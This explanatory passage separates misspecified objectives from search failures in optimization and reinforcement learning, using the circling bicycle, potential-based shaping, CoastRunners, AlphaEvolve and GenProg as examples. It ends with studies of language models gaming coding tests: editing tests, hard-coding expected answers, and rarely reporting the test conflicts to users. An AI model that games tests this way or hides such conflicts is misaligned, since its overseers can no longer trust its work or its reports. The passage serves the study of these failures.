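The climber now ends at 11111 from every start under the deceptive objective, and at 00000 from every start, even 11111, under the misspecified one. But anyone who knows both solutions well enough to build this patch could simply compare their scores. In practice, designers need a way to help the search without changing the ranking, even if they have no example of the intended solution. The most obvious help, a reward for getting closer to the goal, can change the ranking badly.

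### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. A reward for arriving would do little to help a beginner, who falls off long before reaching the goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal, but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, as they explain in a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

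A simplified version of the reward shows why circling paid. Suppose the agent earns one point for every meter it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for every meter it gets farther away. It rides in a circle of radius r whose center is D meters from the goal, with D greater than r. Its distance from the goal then varies between D + r and D − r, so in each loop it gets 2r meters closer and 2r meters farther away:

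reward for one loop = (1 × 2r) + (0 × 2r) = 2r.

At one point per meter of approach, a loop with a radius of 20 meters earns 40 points, and one with a radius of 50 meters earns 100. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 meters away earns 1,000 points for the approach, but only once. The agent earns as much from 25 of the smaller loops or 10 of the larger ones, and it can keep circling. With a penalty of one point per meter of retreat, a loop of radius r would earn 2r − 2r = 0 points.

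Before the designers added the shaping reward, the goal was hard to find, but reaching it scored higher than circling. The shaping reward was meant to make the search easier, but it made the objective misspecified, because enough loops now scored higher than reaching the goal. If the designers compared scores without the shaping reward, a direct ride would outscore the circles, and they would wrongly blame the learning algorithm.

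### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives after t steps counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. If γ is 1, there is no discount, and the agent earns points when its potential rises and loses the same number when the potential falls back.

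Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the shaping rewards along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The terms in γ²Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so does every other term in the middle. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

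γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks toward zero as the run goes on. If γ is 1, the theorem assumes that every run eventually reaches the same final state, and the designers can give that state a potential of zero. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's expected total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same.

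Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) summarizes it, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies in every possible environment. Other kinds may also preserve them in a particular environment, but this isn't guaranteed.

Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle that moves along a row of four places to a goal. Each step between places loses one point, and the last step, into the goal, earns 100. One shaping reward adds 3 points for each step forward between places. The other uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the places and 9 for the goal, so a step forward between places adds 3 points and a step back subtracts 3. In the table below, a detour is one step forward and one step back.

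| Route from the first place | No shaping | Bonus for steps forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, each detour adds a point, so delaying arrival always raises the score. With potentials, each detour lowers the score by two points, as it did without shaping, because the potentials add the same 9 points to all three routes. Those 9 points are the difference in potential between the starting place and the goal.

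### Reading the result of a shaped run

Potential-based shaping can make a solution easier to find without changing how the objective ranks it, so a failure that shaping fixes suggests a problem with the search. The objective is more likely the problem if the agent keeps returning the unwanted solution despite several sensible potentials and plenty of training, and the only fix is to change which solution scores best.

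One failed attempt at shaping shows very little, because the potential may be poorly chosen. If the coffee robot's designers reward it for getting closer to the machine and penalize it equally for moving away, the shaping is potential-based, with Φ equal to minus the straight-line distance to the machine and γ equal to 1. But the robot still has to lose points to leave its dead end. A shaping reward can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still make an objective deceptive.

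The ideal potential is the *value* of each state, meaning the total reward that the best policy would earn on average from that state on. As Klassen notes, learning would be easy with this potential, but designers rarely know the values in advance and have to estimate them. Even a sensible estimate may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested such shaping on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run and found that the robot learned only slightly faster than with ordinary shaping, although the size of the shaping rewards mattered less. The paper adds that most successful robots have learned with simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

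#### Finite training

A fix that works can also mislead, because the theorem is about which policy is best, not which one the agent will have found when training stops. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows how shaping affects the agent during training. Many learners keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward that each action will bring. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping in effect changes where learning starts, because a learner with this shaping makes the same updates throughout training as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values have the potentials added to them.

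A shaped run can therefore mislead in the same way as a search that starts at the intended solution. If the objective is misspecified, shaping may lead the agent to the intended solution first, and training may end before the agent discovers the exploit. The designers would then think shaping had fixed a search failure, although the objective was still misspecified.

Training for longer is one way to check, but it is more reliable to score both the old solution and the one found with the shaped reward on the original reward. If the new solution does not score higher, the original objective is misspecified, even though the agent now behaves well.

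A time limit on each run causes a different problem. If the run stops before the agent reaches the final state, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where the agent is. Suppose γ is 1, and the original reward gives 5 points to the intended solution and 4 to the unwanted one. If the intended run stops in a state with a potential of 0 and the unwanted run in a state with a potential of 3, their scores become 5 and 7, ignoring the −Φ(s₀) that both share, so the shaping reverses their ranking. Designers can prevent this by counting the potential as zero at the end of every run, including runs cut off by the time limit.

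### Mistaking a step toward the goal for the goal

The bicycle's designers rewarded progress but forgot to penalize losing it. A related mistake is to reward an agent for being in a promising position, as if that position were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a very small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible behavior.

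The example has three states. The agent earns nothing in the common state, and each step on which it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, an intermediate state where it loses one point per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which earns M points and sends it back to the common state.

Let ε be 1/100 and M be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is stay at the stepping stone forever, which earns −1 per step.

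Suppose the designers know that the stepping stone leads somewhere good and give it 5 points instead of −1. A full round then earns 105 points in 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, but staying at the stepping stone earns 5 per step. The agent that maximizes this reward never moves on, and it gets the worst possible result under the true reward. The same happens with any stepping-stone reward above about 0.99 points, which is less than 1% of the reward for reaching the terminal goal.

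Marklund and colleagues describe such a reward as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V of each state, up to a change of scale and a constant:

(1 − β) r + β V, with β greater than 0.

They prove that for any fixed β, however small, an agent that maximizes the mixture ends up earning −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in a low-reward state with a high value.

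The damage comes from rewarding the agent with the value again at every step. Value is harmless if the designers use it as a potential. Without discounting, the agent would then gain the stepping stone's potential once, on arrival, and nothing more for staying. Over a full round, the gains and losses would cancel.

#### Rewards learned from people's choices

This confusion can arise even if nobody adds a shaping reward. Some reward models learn from people's choices between short clips of behavior. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip, but they may also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with the future in mind, and there are enough comparisons, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent again stays at the stepping stone.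 With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which can have the same result.

One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually extend the time. A reward function learned from experts' choices between therapy transcripts might give credit for each short success. A cured patient leaves, which ends the reward, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

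Something like this happened in Montezuma's Revenge in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. The learned reward gave it points for being on the top rung for as long as it stayed there. Salimans and Chen also used human knowledge to get an agent through this game, but only to choose where practice runs started. The game's score remained the objective, so a full run that collected the key still scored higher than one that stopped on the ladder.

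## Catalogued examples in which one solution clearly scores higher

The circling bicycle and the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge both appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna started in 2018. That list and the anecdotes gathered by Lehman and colleagues are the two main collections of cases where an optimizer produced a result its designers did not want.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They counted an outcome as surprising if it differed significantly from what the experimenters had expected, so some of the surprises are welcome. Only one of their four categories covers misspecified fitness functions. The others cover bugs that evolution exploited, solutions that exceeded what the experimenters thought evolution would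 produce, and solutions that resemble those in nature.

Krakovna's list is narrower and covers solutions that satisfy an objective literally without achieving its purpose. She meant it to leave out solutions that are merely suboptimal. Anyone can submit an example. The list began with about 30 entries and had around 60 by April 2020, and a copy from April 2024 has 62. Fourteen of the 62 cite Lehman and colleagues' collection. The list has columns for a description, a video and the original source, but none for scores.

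Krakovna and colleagues claim that these examples come from misspecification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". If so, the unwanted solution in each example should score at least as high as the intended one. Few accounts report both scores, but several give enough information to work out which is higher.

### Scores that no intended solution can reach

CoastRunners is a video game about a boat race. Researchers at OpenAI used it to test reinforcement learning agents because they assumed that a high score would mean good racing. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

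OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the circling boat scored higher than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way. Even a perfect racer would score lower, so the objective is misspecified. The boat also scored 20% more than human players on average, but that result alone could reflect a weak reference, because a better racer might have outscored the boat.

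Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best, while OpenAI describes them as the way the game itself awards points. The difference affects how the reward can be fixed. The bicycle's designers could have kept their reward for arriving and made the reward for progress potential-based. Doing the same to the points for targets in CoastRunners would make those points cancel out and leave nothing that favored finishing the race.

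#### An impossible score in mathematics

A mathematical proof can also set a limit on what an intended solution can score. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite computer programs and an evolutionary algorithm to keep the versions that score well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. One of them asks for a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself:

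J(f) = [ smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for t between 0 and 1 ] / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

The numerator is the overlap at the worst shift, and the denominator stops a function from scoring well just by being large. Mathematicians had already found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that no function can score more than 0.411.

AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores. The researchers had let it propose any function, and their program estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in these estimates. Suppose, for example, that a program estimates the denominator from the function's height at 1,000 points, and the numerator from other points. If the function dips almost to zero at exactly those 1,000 points, the program will estimate its area as almost zero, and dividing by the square of that estimate gives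 a huge score.

A score above the proven limit can only come from a scoring error, so the verdict doesn't depend on finding a good reference. The formula was correct, but the estimates that went into it were wrong, as with the Metaworld planner. AlphaEvolve was maximizing the program's output rather than the formula's true value, so its objective was misspecified. Georgiev and colleagues say that on a second attempt they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width, whose integrals are easy to compute exactly.

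They found similar loopholes elsewhere in the project. Some of their checking programs tested a condition, such as whether a function is positive everywhere, at only a limited number of points. Others relied on answers from cheap language models that made mistakes. For one problem, they compared a fast checking program that used rounded decimals, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which reports later work with AlphaEvolve, lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics among the tasks still left to the mathematician.

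### Scores that beat the best known design

More often, there is no proven limit, and the only comparison is with the best acceptable solution that anyone has found.

Peter Krčah evolved simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. In his first experiments, as Lehman and colleagues relate, a creature's fitness was the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimeters tall and jumped about 7 centimeters off the ground, but some were tall towers that never moved. If we assume that every creature's center of gravity is halfway up its body, a 7-centimeter jump raises a 15-centimeter creature's center of gravity from about 7.5 to 14.5 centimeters. A tower taller than about 29 centimeters scores higher by standing still.

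Krčah then changed the fitness function to measure how high a creature lifted the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. When he ran evolution again, some creatures scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumps had. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the creature turned over.

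The tenfold figure needs some care because the two experiments measured different things. But a creature that jumps 7 centimeters would score about 7 centimeters under the second measure, or somewhat more if it pulled up its legs, so the toppling creatures were far ahead of the only jumpers available for comparison. A much better jumper might exist, but doubling the length of a pole roughly doubles how high its foot can swing, so toppling should score higher unless something limits the creatures' size.

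#### A lens 20 meters thick

In the second example, the reference came from an earlier search. Lehman and colleagues describe the problem of designing a system of lenses. A study using a different kind of optimization algorithm had identified two families of designs as probably optimal. Christian Gagné and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm and found a design that was better by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick.

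If the older designs were practical to build, the objective ranked an absurd lens system above sensible ones and was misspecified. The older search had also failed, because it missed a design that scored twice as well. That failure hid the fault in the objective, since the older designs gave no reason to add a limit on thickness.

The verdict is a little less certain than for CoastRunners. Nobody has shown that every practical design scores lower than the thick lens, and since the older search missed one much better design, it may have missed others. Designers could check by limiting the thickness, running the evolutionary search again and scoring the best result on the original objective. If that result beat the thick lens, the evolutionary search would also have missed a better design.

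### Search failures with a known better score

AlphaEvolve also missed solutions that score higher. A *Nikodym set* is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The plane is a grid of q² points with its own rules about which points form a line. Georgiev and colleagues wanted the smallest possible Nikodym sets. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to build one with about q² − q^(3/2) points.

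AlphaEvolve at first found only larger sets, of size q² minus some multiple of q log q. The researchers then repeated the experiment, but told the system that a set of about q² − q^(3/2) points was possible. (For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 11 times q log q.) AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the known size in several different ways. The hint changed where it looked but not how sets scored, so the first run was a search failure.

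Mathematicians have proved that the best possible score on a problem about averages of functions is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 on its own, and about 1.533 in a different mode with hints from a published construction. The proof guarantees that higher scores are possible, which is enough to diagnose this failure without an example of the intended solution.

Missing an expected score is weaker evidence of a search failure than missing one proven to be achievable. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers made a certain inequality hold for every polynomial whose roots sum to zero. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, and gave it a higher score the fewer pairs remained. It could not rule them all out. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of the roots summing to zero, which meant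 that the polynomials they expected did not exist. The result could have been mistaken for a search failure. Another mathematician later proved the two stronger inequalities that AlphaEvolve's results had suggested.

### Habits that stop an agent from learning

A failed search can also produce an agent with a simple habit that works moderately well. In a T-maze, the agent reaches the end of a corridor and has to choose the left or right arm, one of which holds a better reward. The better reward sometimes moves, so a good agent learns from experience where to go. Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009), in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, evolved neural networks for such a maze and found that evolution tends to settle on fixed habits rather than learning.

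Suppose an agent makes 100 trips. A one-point reward is on the left for the first 50 trips and on the right for the last 50. The agent goes left on its first trip.

| Rule for the next trip | Score |
|---|---|
| Always turn left | 50 |
| Change direction every time | 50 |
| Change direction after finding the reward, repeat the turn after missing it | 2 |
| Repeat the turn after finding the reward, change direction after missing it | 99 |

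The last agent is the only one that learns usefully. The third agent also adjusts to what it finds, but in the wrong direction, and scores far lower than an agent that ignores its experience. A network that begins to develop the ability to learn may therefore score lower than one with fixed behavior, even though a fully developed learner would beat both.

Risi and colleagues similarly argue that early in evolution, a network can raise its fitness more easily without learning, and the advantage of learning may be small. They built a maze with adjustable deceptiveness, in which novelty search did significantly better than fitness-based search. Novelty search has an advantage because learning changes an agent's behavior even before it improves the agent's score. The objective ranks learners highest, so the poor result of fitness-based search is a search failure, and novelty search's success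 is good evidence that deception caused it.

#### Dying to replay Level 1

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and for knocking the coyote out. The player loses a life by touching the coyote. Running away is enough to avoid the coyote on Level 1, but reinforcement learning agents often learn to die there on purpose. Dying at the right moment lets an agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a local optimum that no human player would be stuck in.

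The agent prefers Level 1 because it rarely reaches Level 2 and so plays it badly. Suppose it can score 3,000 points by dying on purpose and replaying part of Level 1, while a beginner scores 500 on Level 2 and an expert scores 10,000. If the agent stops dying on purpose, it immediately loses 2,500 points, and it would have to accept lower scores until it had mastered Level 2. With these numbers, skilled play scores higher than deliberate death, so the problem is in the search.

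Saunders and colleagues studied how to prevent disasters during training, counting any death on Level 1 as a disaster. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked actions that would have killed it. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate these decisions and take over the blocking. The first version worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, and the network failed to detect the danger. Earlier spikes in the death rate had come with lower rewards, but these deaths raised the reward. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data, a new blocking network cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

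The new way of dying doesn't show whether the objective is deceptive or misspecified, because an agent would look for another route to the same points in either case. But if an agent that can't die on Level 1 eventually masters Level 2, the researchers could compare its score in the unmodified game with the score of an agent that dies on purpose. Saunders and colleagues do not make this comparison. They base their verdict, which is probably right, on how human players behave. The objective could still have a second fault, because a player who had mastered Level 2 might score even more by using spare lives to replay Level 1. A stronger search would then bring back the deliberate deaths.

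#### A robot on its back

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. In another blog post from 2018, Irpan describes an agent that learned to move forward while lying on its back. His best guess is that the agent first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that throwing itself into a flip earned a little more. By then it was landing on its back every time, and learning to push itself along from there was easier than learning to get up and run.

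At each stage the agent did what increased its reward from its current position, and it ended up on its back, which is hard to recover from. Irpan uses the case to illustrate how a learner can get stuck in a local optimum even when the reward is good. This is plausible because robots that run upright can go fast, but confirming it would require comparing the total reward of both gaits. If the robot were faster on its back, the reward would be misspecified for anyone who wanted it to run on its feet.

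Krakovna's list includes a different HalfCheetah agent, also rewarded for forward speed, that exploited the simulator until the numbers became too large for the computer to store. Such an overflow can produce a speed that no running robot could match, so the objective was probably misspecified. The same robot and much the same reward can therefore lead to either failure, depending on what the search finds.

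### Testing the claim about misspecification

The table collects the scores, with a judgment of how certain each verdict is.

| Example | Stated objective | Score of the unwanted solution | Best reference score | Verdict | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Points for hitting targets | 20% above human players | Human average; no normal finish can match the agent | Misspecified | Very high |
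| AlphaEvolve, overlapping functions | Overlap, estimated numerically | Above 0.411 | About 0.37, with a proven limit of 0.411 | Misspecified | Very high |
| Krčah's jumpers | Height of the block that started lowest | Nearly ten times the earlier jumps | About 7 cm | Misspecified | High |
| Thick lens | Formal measure of lens quality | Twice as good as the reference | Designs once thought optimal | Misspecified | Fairly high |
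| AlphaEvolve, Nikodym sets | Number of points (fewer is better) | q² minus a multiple of q log q | About q² − q^(3/2) | Search failure | Very high |
| T-maze | Reward over many trips | Below that of a learner | Higher, by a margin that depends on the maze | Search failure through deception | High |
| Road Runner | Game score | No figure | No figure, but human players don't get stuck | Search failure | Moderate |
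| HalfCheetah on its back | Reward for running forward | No figure | No figure | Search failure | Moderate |

Krakovna and colleagues' claim holds for the first four examples. Of the four search failures, only Road Runner is on Krakovna's list. The list includes two other stories from Irpan's post but not the robot on its back, which fits her aim of excluding solutions that are merely suboptimal. That standard would probably exclude Road Runner too. Its entry says the agent kills itself "to avoid losing in level 2" but doesn't mention that a skilled player could score higher by going on.

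One way to defend the claim is to use "task specification" broadly, as Krakovna and colleagues do, to include the training environment as well as the reward. In that sense, the Road Runner experiments misspecified the task by using a game that sends dead players back to easy points. But designers can almost always imagine an environment in which the search would have succeeded. If that were enough for misspecification, the five-bit trap would be misspecified too, and the term would no longer help anyone decide whether to repair the objective or the search.

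The better defense is to apply the definition of specification gaming strictly. An agent told to score as many points as possible has not satisfied even the literal objective if it stops at a low score. Search failures then don't count as specification gaming, and the claim is true by definition. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether an odd behavior belongs on the list just by watching it, without comparing scores.

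In another entry, an agent playing the Atari game Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for what the list calls a small amount of reward. This may be a search failure, since a player who moves through the building would presumably earn more. But small rewards can add up, as they did for the bicycle, so staying on the first floor may be the highest-scoring way to play if the agent can repeat the kill often enough before the game ends. Comparing the agent's total score for a whole game with a competent player's would show which it is, but the list gives neither score.

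## When the exploit and the intended solution score the same

The circling boat in CoastRunners scored higher than any normal race could. But many objectives have a maximum score, such as passing every test, that both the intended solution and an exploit can reach, so comparing their scores can't tell them apart.

Ng's Optimization Verification test treats a tie as a fault in the objective, J, which should have given the better solution a strictly higher score. An optimizer that returns either solution has maximized J, but which one the designers get still depends on the search.

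Suppose 11111 in the five-bit function scores 4, the same as 00000. A search that scores all 32 strings and breaks the tie at random returns 11111 half the time. The one-bit hill climber still returns 11111 from only 6 of the 32 starts, or 19%. Raising the score of 11111 to 5 makes the exhaustive search return it every time but doesn't change the climber's results. The bad result therefore occurs both because the objective doesn't separate the two solutions and because the climber usually reaches the unwanted one first.

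A simple model shows how much the second cause matters. Suppose each new candidate has a probability h of being an honest solution with the top score and a probability e of being an exploit with the top score. If the search stops at the first candidate with the top score, the chance that it has stopped at an exploit is

e + (1 − e − h)e + (1 − e − h)²e + … = e / (e + h).

If e is 1% and h is 9%, one result in ten is an exploit. If the task gets harder and h falls to 0.1%, exploits make up 91% of the results, even though the objective hasn't changed. Designers can lower this share by changing the tests so that exploits fail, which reduces e, or by helping the search find honest solutions, which raises h. Real searches learn from earlier candidates, so the formula is only a rough guide.

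### The sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs. Users supply a program and a set of tests, and the fitness function counts how many tests a modified program passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list.

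A test that only checks whether a program's output is in order will pass an empty list, because an empty list has no number that comes before a smaller one. The output of a correct sort also passes. The empty list is probably easier to find, since many different edits stop a program from producing output, while a real repair has to correct the faulty part and leave the rest working.

In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk about the lessons of GenProg, Weimer (2013) reports that more tests led to better repairs of the sorting program. A useful extra test would check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Given 3, 1, 2, a correct sort still passes, but a program that returns an empty list fails.

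In another of Weimer's examples, a small web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. With five tests, GenProg closed the hole by removing POST handling altogether. With a sixth test, it produced a high-quality repair, so the main problem in this case was the tests rather than GenProg's ability to find a good solution.

Weimer also suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. This is an easy way to look for ties because it requires neither a search nor a reference solution. If an empty program gets full marks, the intended solution can't score higher.

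#### Deleted target files

In a related project, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one program had deleted the target files, and with the files missing, the test function gave every program a perfect score.

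Here the designers would have to restore the files and run each program separately before comparing scores. The peers would then lose their perfect scores. The program that deletes the files would keep its perfect score, because it would delete them again before the comparison, and would therefore tie with a correct program.

Lehman and colleagues say only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviors eventually stopped such tricks. Either remedy could work here. If a missing target file counts as a failure, the program that deletes it scores lower than a correct one. Making the files read-only prevents the exploit, so the objective can stay as it is.

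#### How common are wrong patches that pass?

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted correct patches and wrong patches that passed every test for 69 real defects in eight large open-source programs. They used two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, which generate many candidate patches and run the tests on each. For 45 of the defects, none of the search spaces they tried contained a correct patch, and for 15 of the other 24, no search space contained more than one. The wrong patches were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any of the other programs, wrong patches were only tens of times as common.

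With 300 wrong patches for every correct one, a search in random order would return a wrong patch 300 times out of 301. Prophet instead starts with the patches that most resemble successful human repairs. Its standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of them. A good search order can therefore make up for weak tests, at least when the designers have information that the tests leave out.

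A larger search space contained correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found fewer correct patches in it, partly because they first came across a wrong patch that passed the tests. Long and Rinard also note that most patches from GenProg and two similar systems simply deleted functionality.

Smith, Barr and colleagues point out that early evaluations of repair systems judged patches by the same tests the systems used to find them. Such an evaluation can't distinguish a correct fix from an exploit that scores the same, because every patch it examines has already passed those tests.

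### Food, poison, food, poison

The next tie came from the order of the test cases. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) evolved neural networks that had to learn which items were food and which were poison. The program chose the poisonous items at random for each lifetime, so evolution could not build the answers into a network. A network saw one item at a time and either ate it or left it. Eating food triggered a reward signal, and eating poison triggered a punishment signal. A network had to eat all the food and no poison to get the highest fitness.

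Lehman and colleagues report that in an early version, some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The items always alternated between food and poison, so a network didn't need to identify them. After eating food, it could skip the next item and eat the one after that.

The published experiment gives an idea of how the two strategies compare. A lifetime has three years, each with a summer and a winter of five days. Every day, the network sees that season's four items once, two of them poisonous, which makes 120 decisions in all. Suppose a learner tries each new item once and never forgets the result. It eats two poisonous items in the first summer and two in the first winter, and gets the other 116 decisions right. If the early version had the same dimensions, the scores would be:

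| Strategy | Correct decisions, alternating order | Correct decisions, random order (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which items are poisonous | 116 | 116 |
| Skip one item after eating food | 120 | 65 |
| Eat everything | 60 | 60 |

The exploit scores only slightly higher than the intended solution, because a learner has to make a few mistakes first. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order of the items. They didn't need a new fitness formula, because a learner scores just as well when the order is random, while the exploit does little better than eating everything.

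The exploit was also easier to evolve because it needs little more than a connection from the reward signal to the output. A learner also needs connections from the items and special neurons that adjust those connections after a reward or punishment. One version of the published experiment selected for fewer connections as well as better performance. With alternating items, this would have given the exploit a further advantage.

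### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Like GenProg, language models that write code often work toward passing a set of tests. When a model passes, its score is the same whether it solved the problem or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by altering the tests so that an honest solution must fail.

The researchers started from two existing task sets, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs in open-source software. They then had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected answer with a wrong one. In one puzzle, the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it. For SWE-bench, they kept an altered test only if both the known correct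 patch and an empty patch failed it. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks of each type.

Models had instructions to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Models cheated much less on the LiveCodeBench puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

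Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. GPT-5 once passed two tests that required different strings by creating an object that counted as equal to any string.

The published rates are approximate because some of the benchmark's altered test files were broken. Some would not compile, for example. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones.

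#### What the cheating rate measures

On these tasks, the exploit passes and every honest solution fails, so the tests are misspecified by design. The cheating rate shows how often a model finds and uses an exploit. It can change a great deal while the tests stay the same, as these results for GPT-5 on conflicting tasks show:

| Change | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
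| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions in place of looser ones | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models search more by submitting several times increased both cheating and legitimate solutions. Averaged over all models, the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones rose from 33% to 38%.

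In the newest results, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the model. In September and October 2026, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested five models on 20 impossible coding tasks, with 120 runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 combined runs, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas. Only 27% of the 264 runs with cheating ended with the model clearly explaining the conflict to the user.

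### Cheating on tasks that have a solution

On a solvable task, an honest solution and an exploit can both pass every test. If models use the exploit more often as the task gets harder, even though it is equally available, the likely reason is that they find fewer honest solutions. The objective is still flawed because it accepts the exploit, but the increase comes from the search.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They gave five language models access to simulated files. One file contained the solution, and another contained the game's source code, with a bug that a player could exploit. A program recorded any use of either. Each model played ten games of each puzzle at each of five difficulty levels. For most models and puzzles, cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

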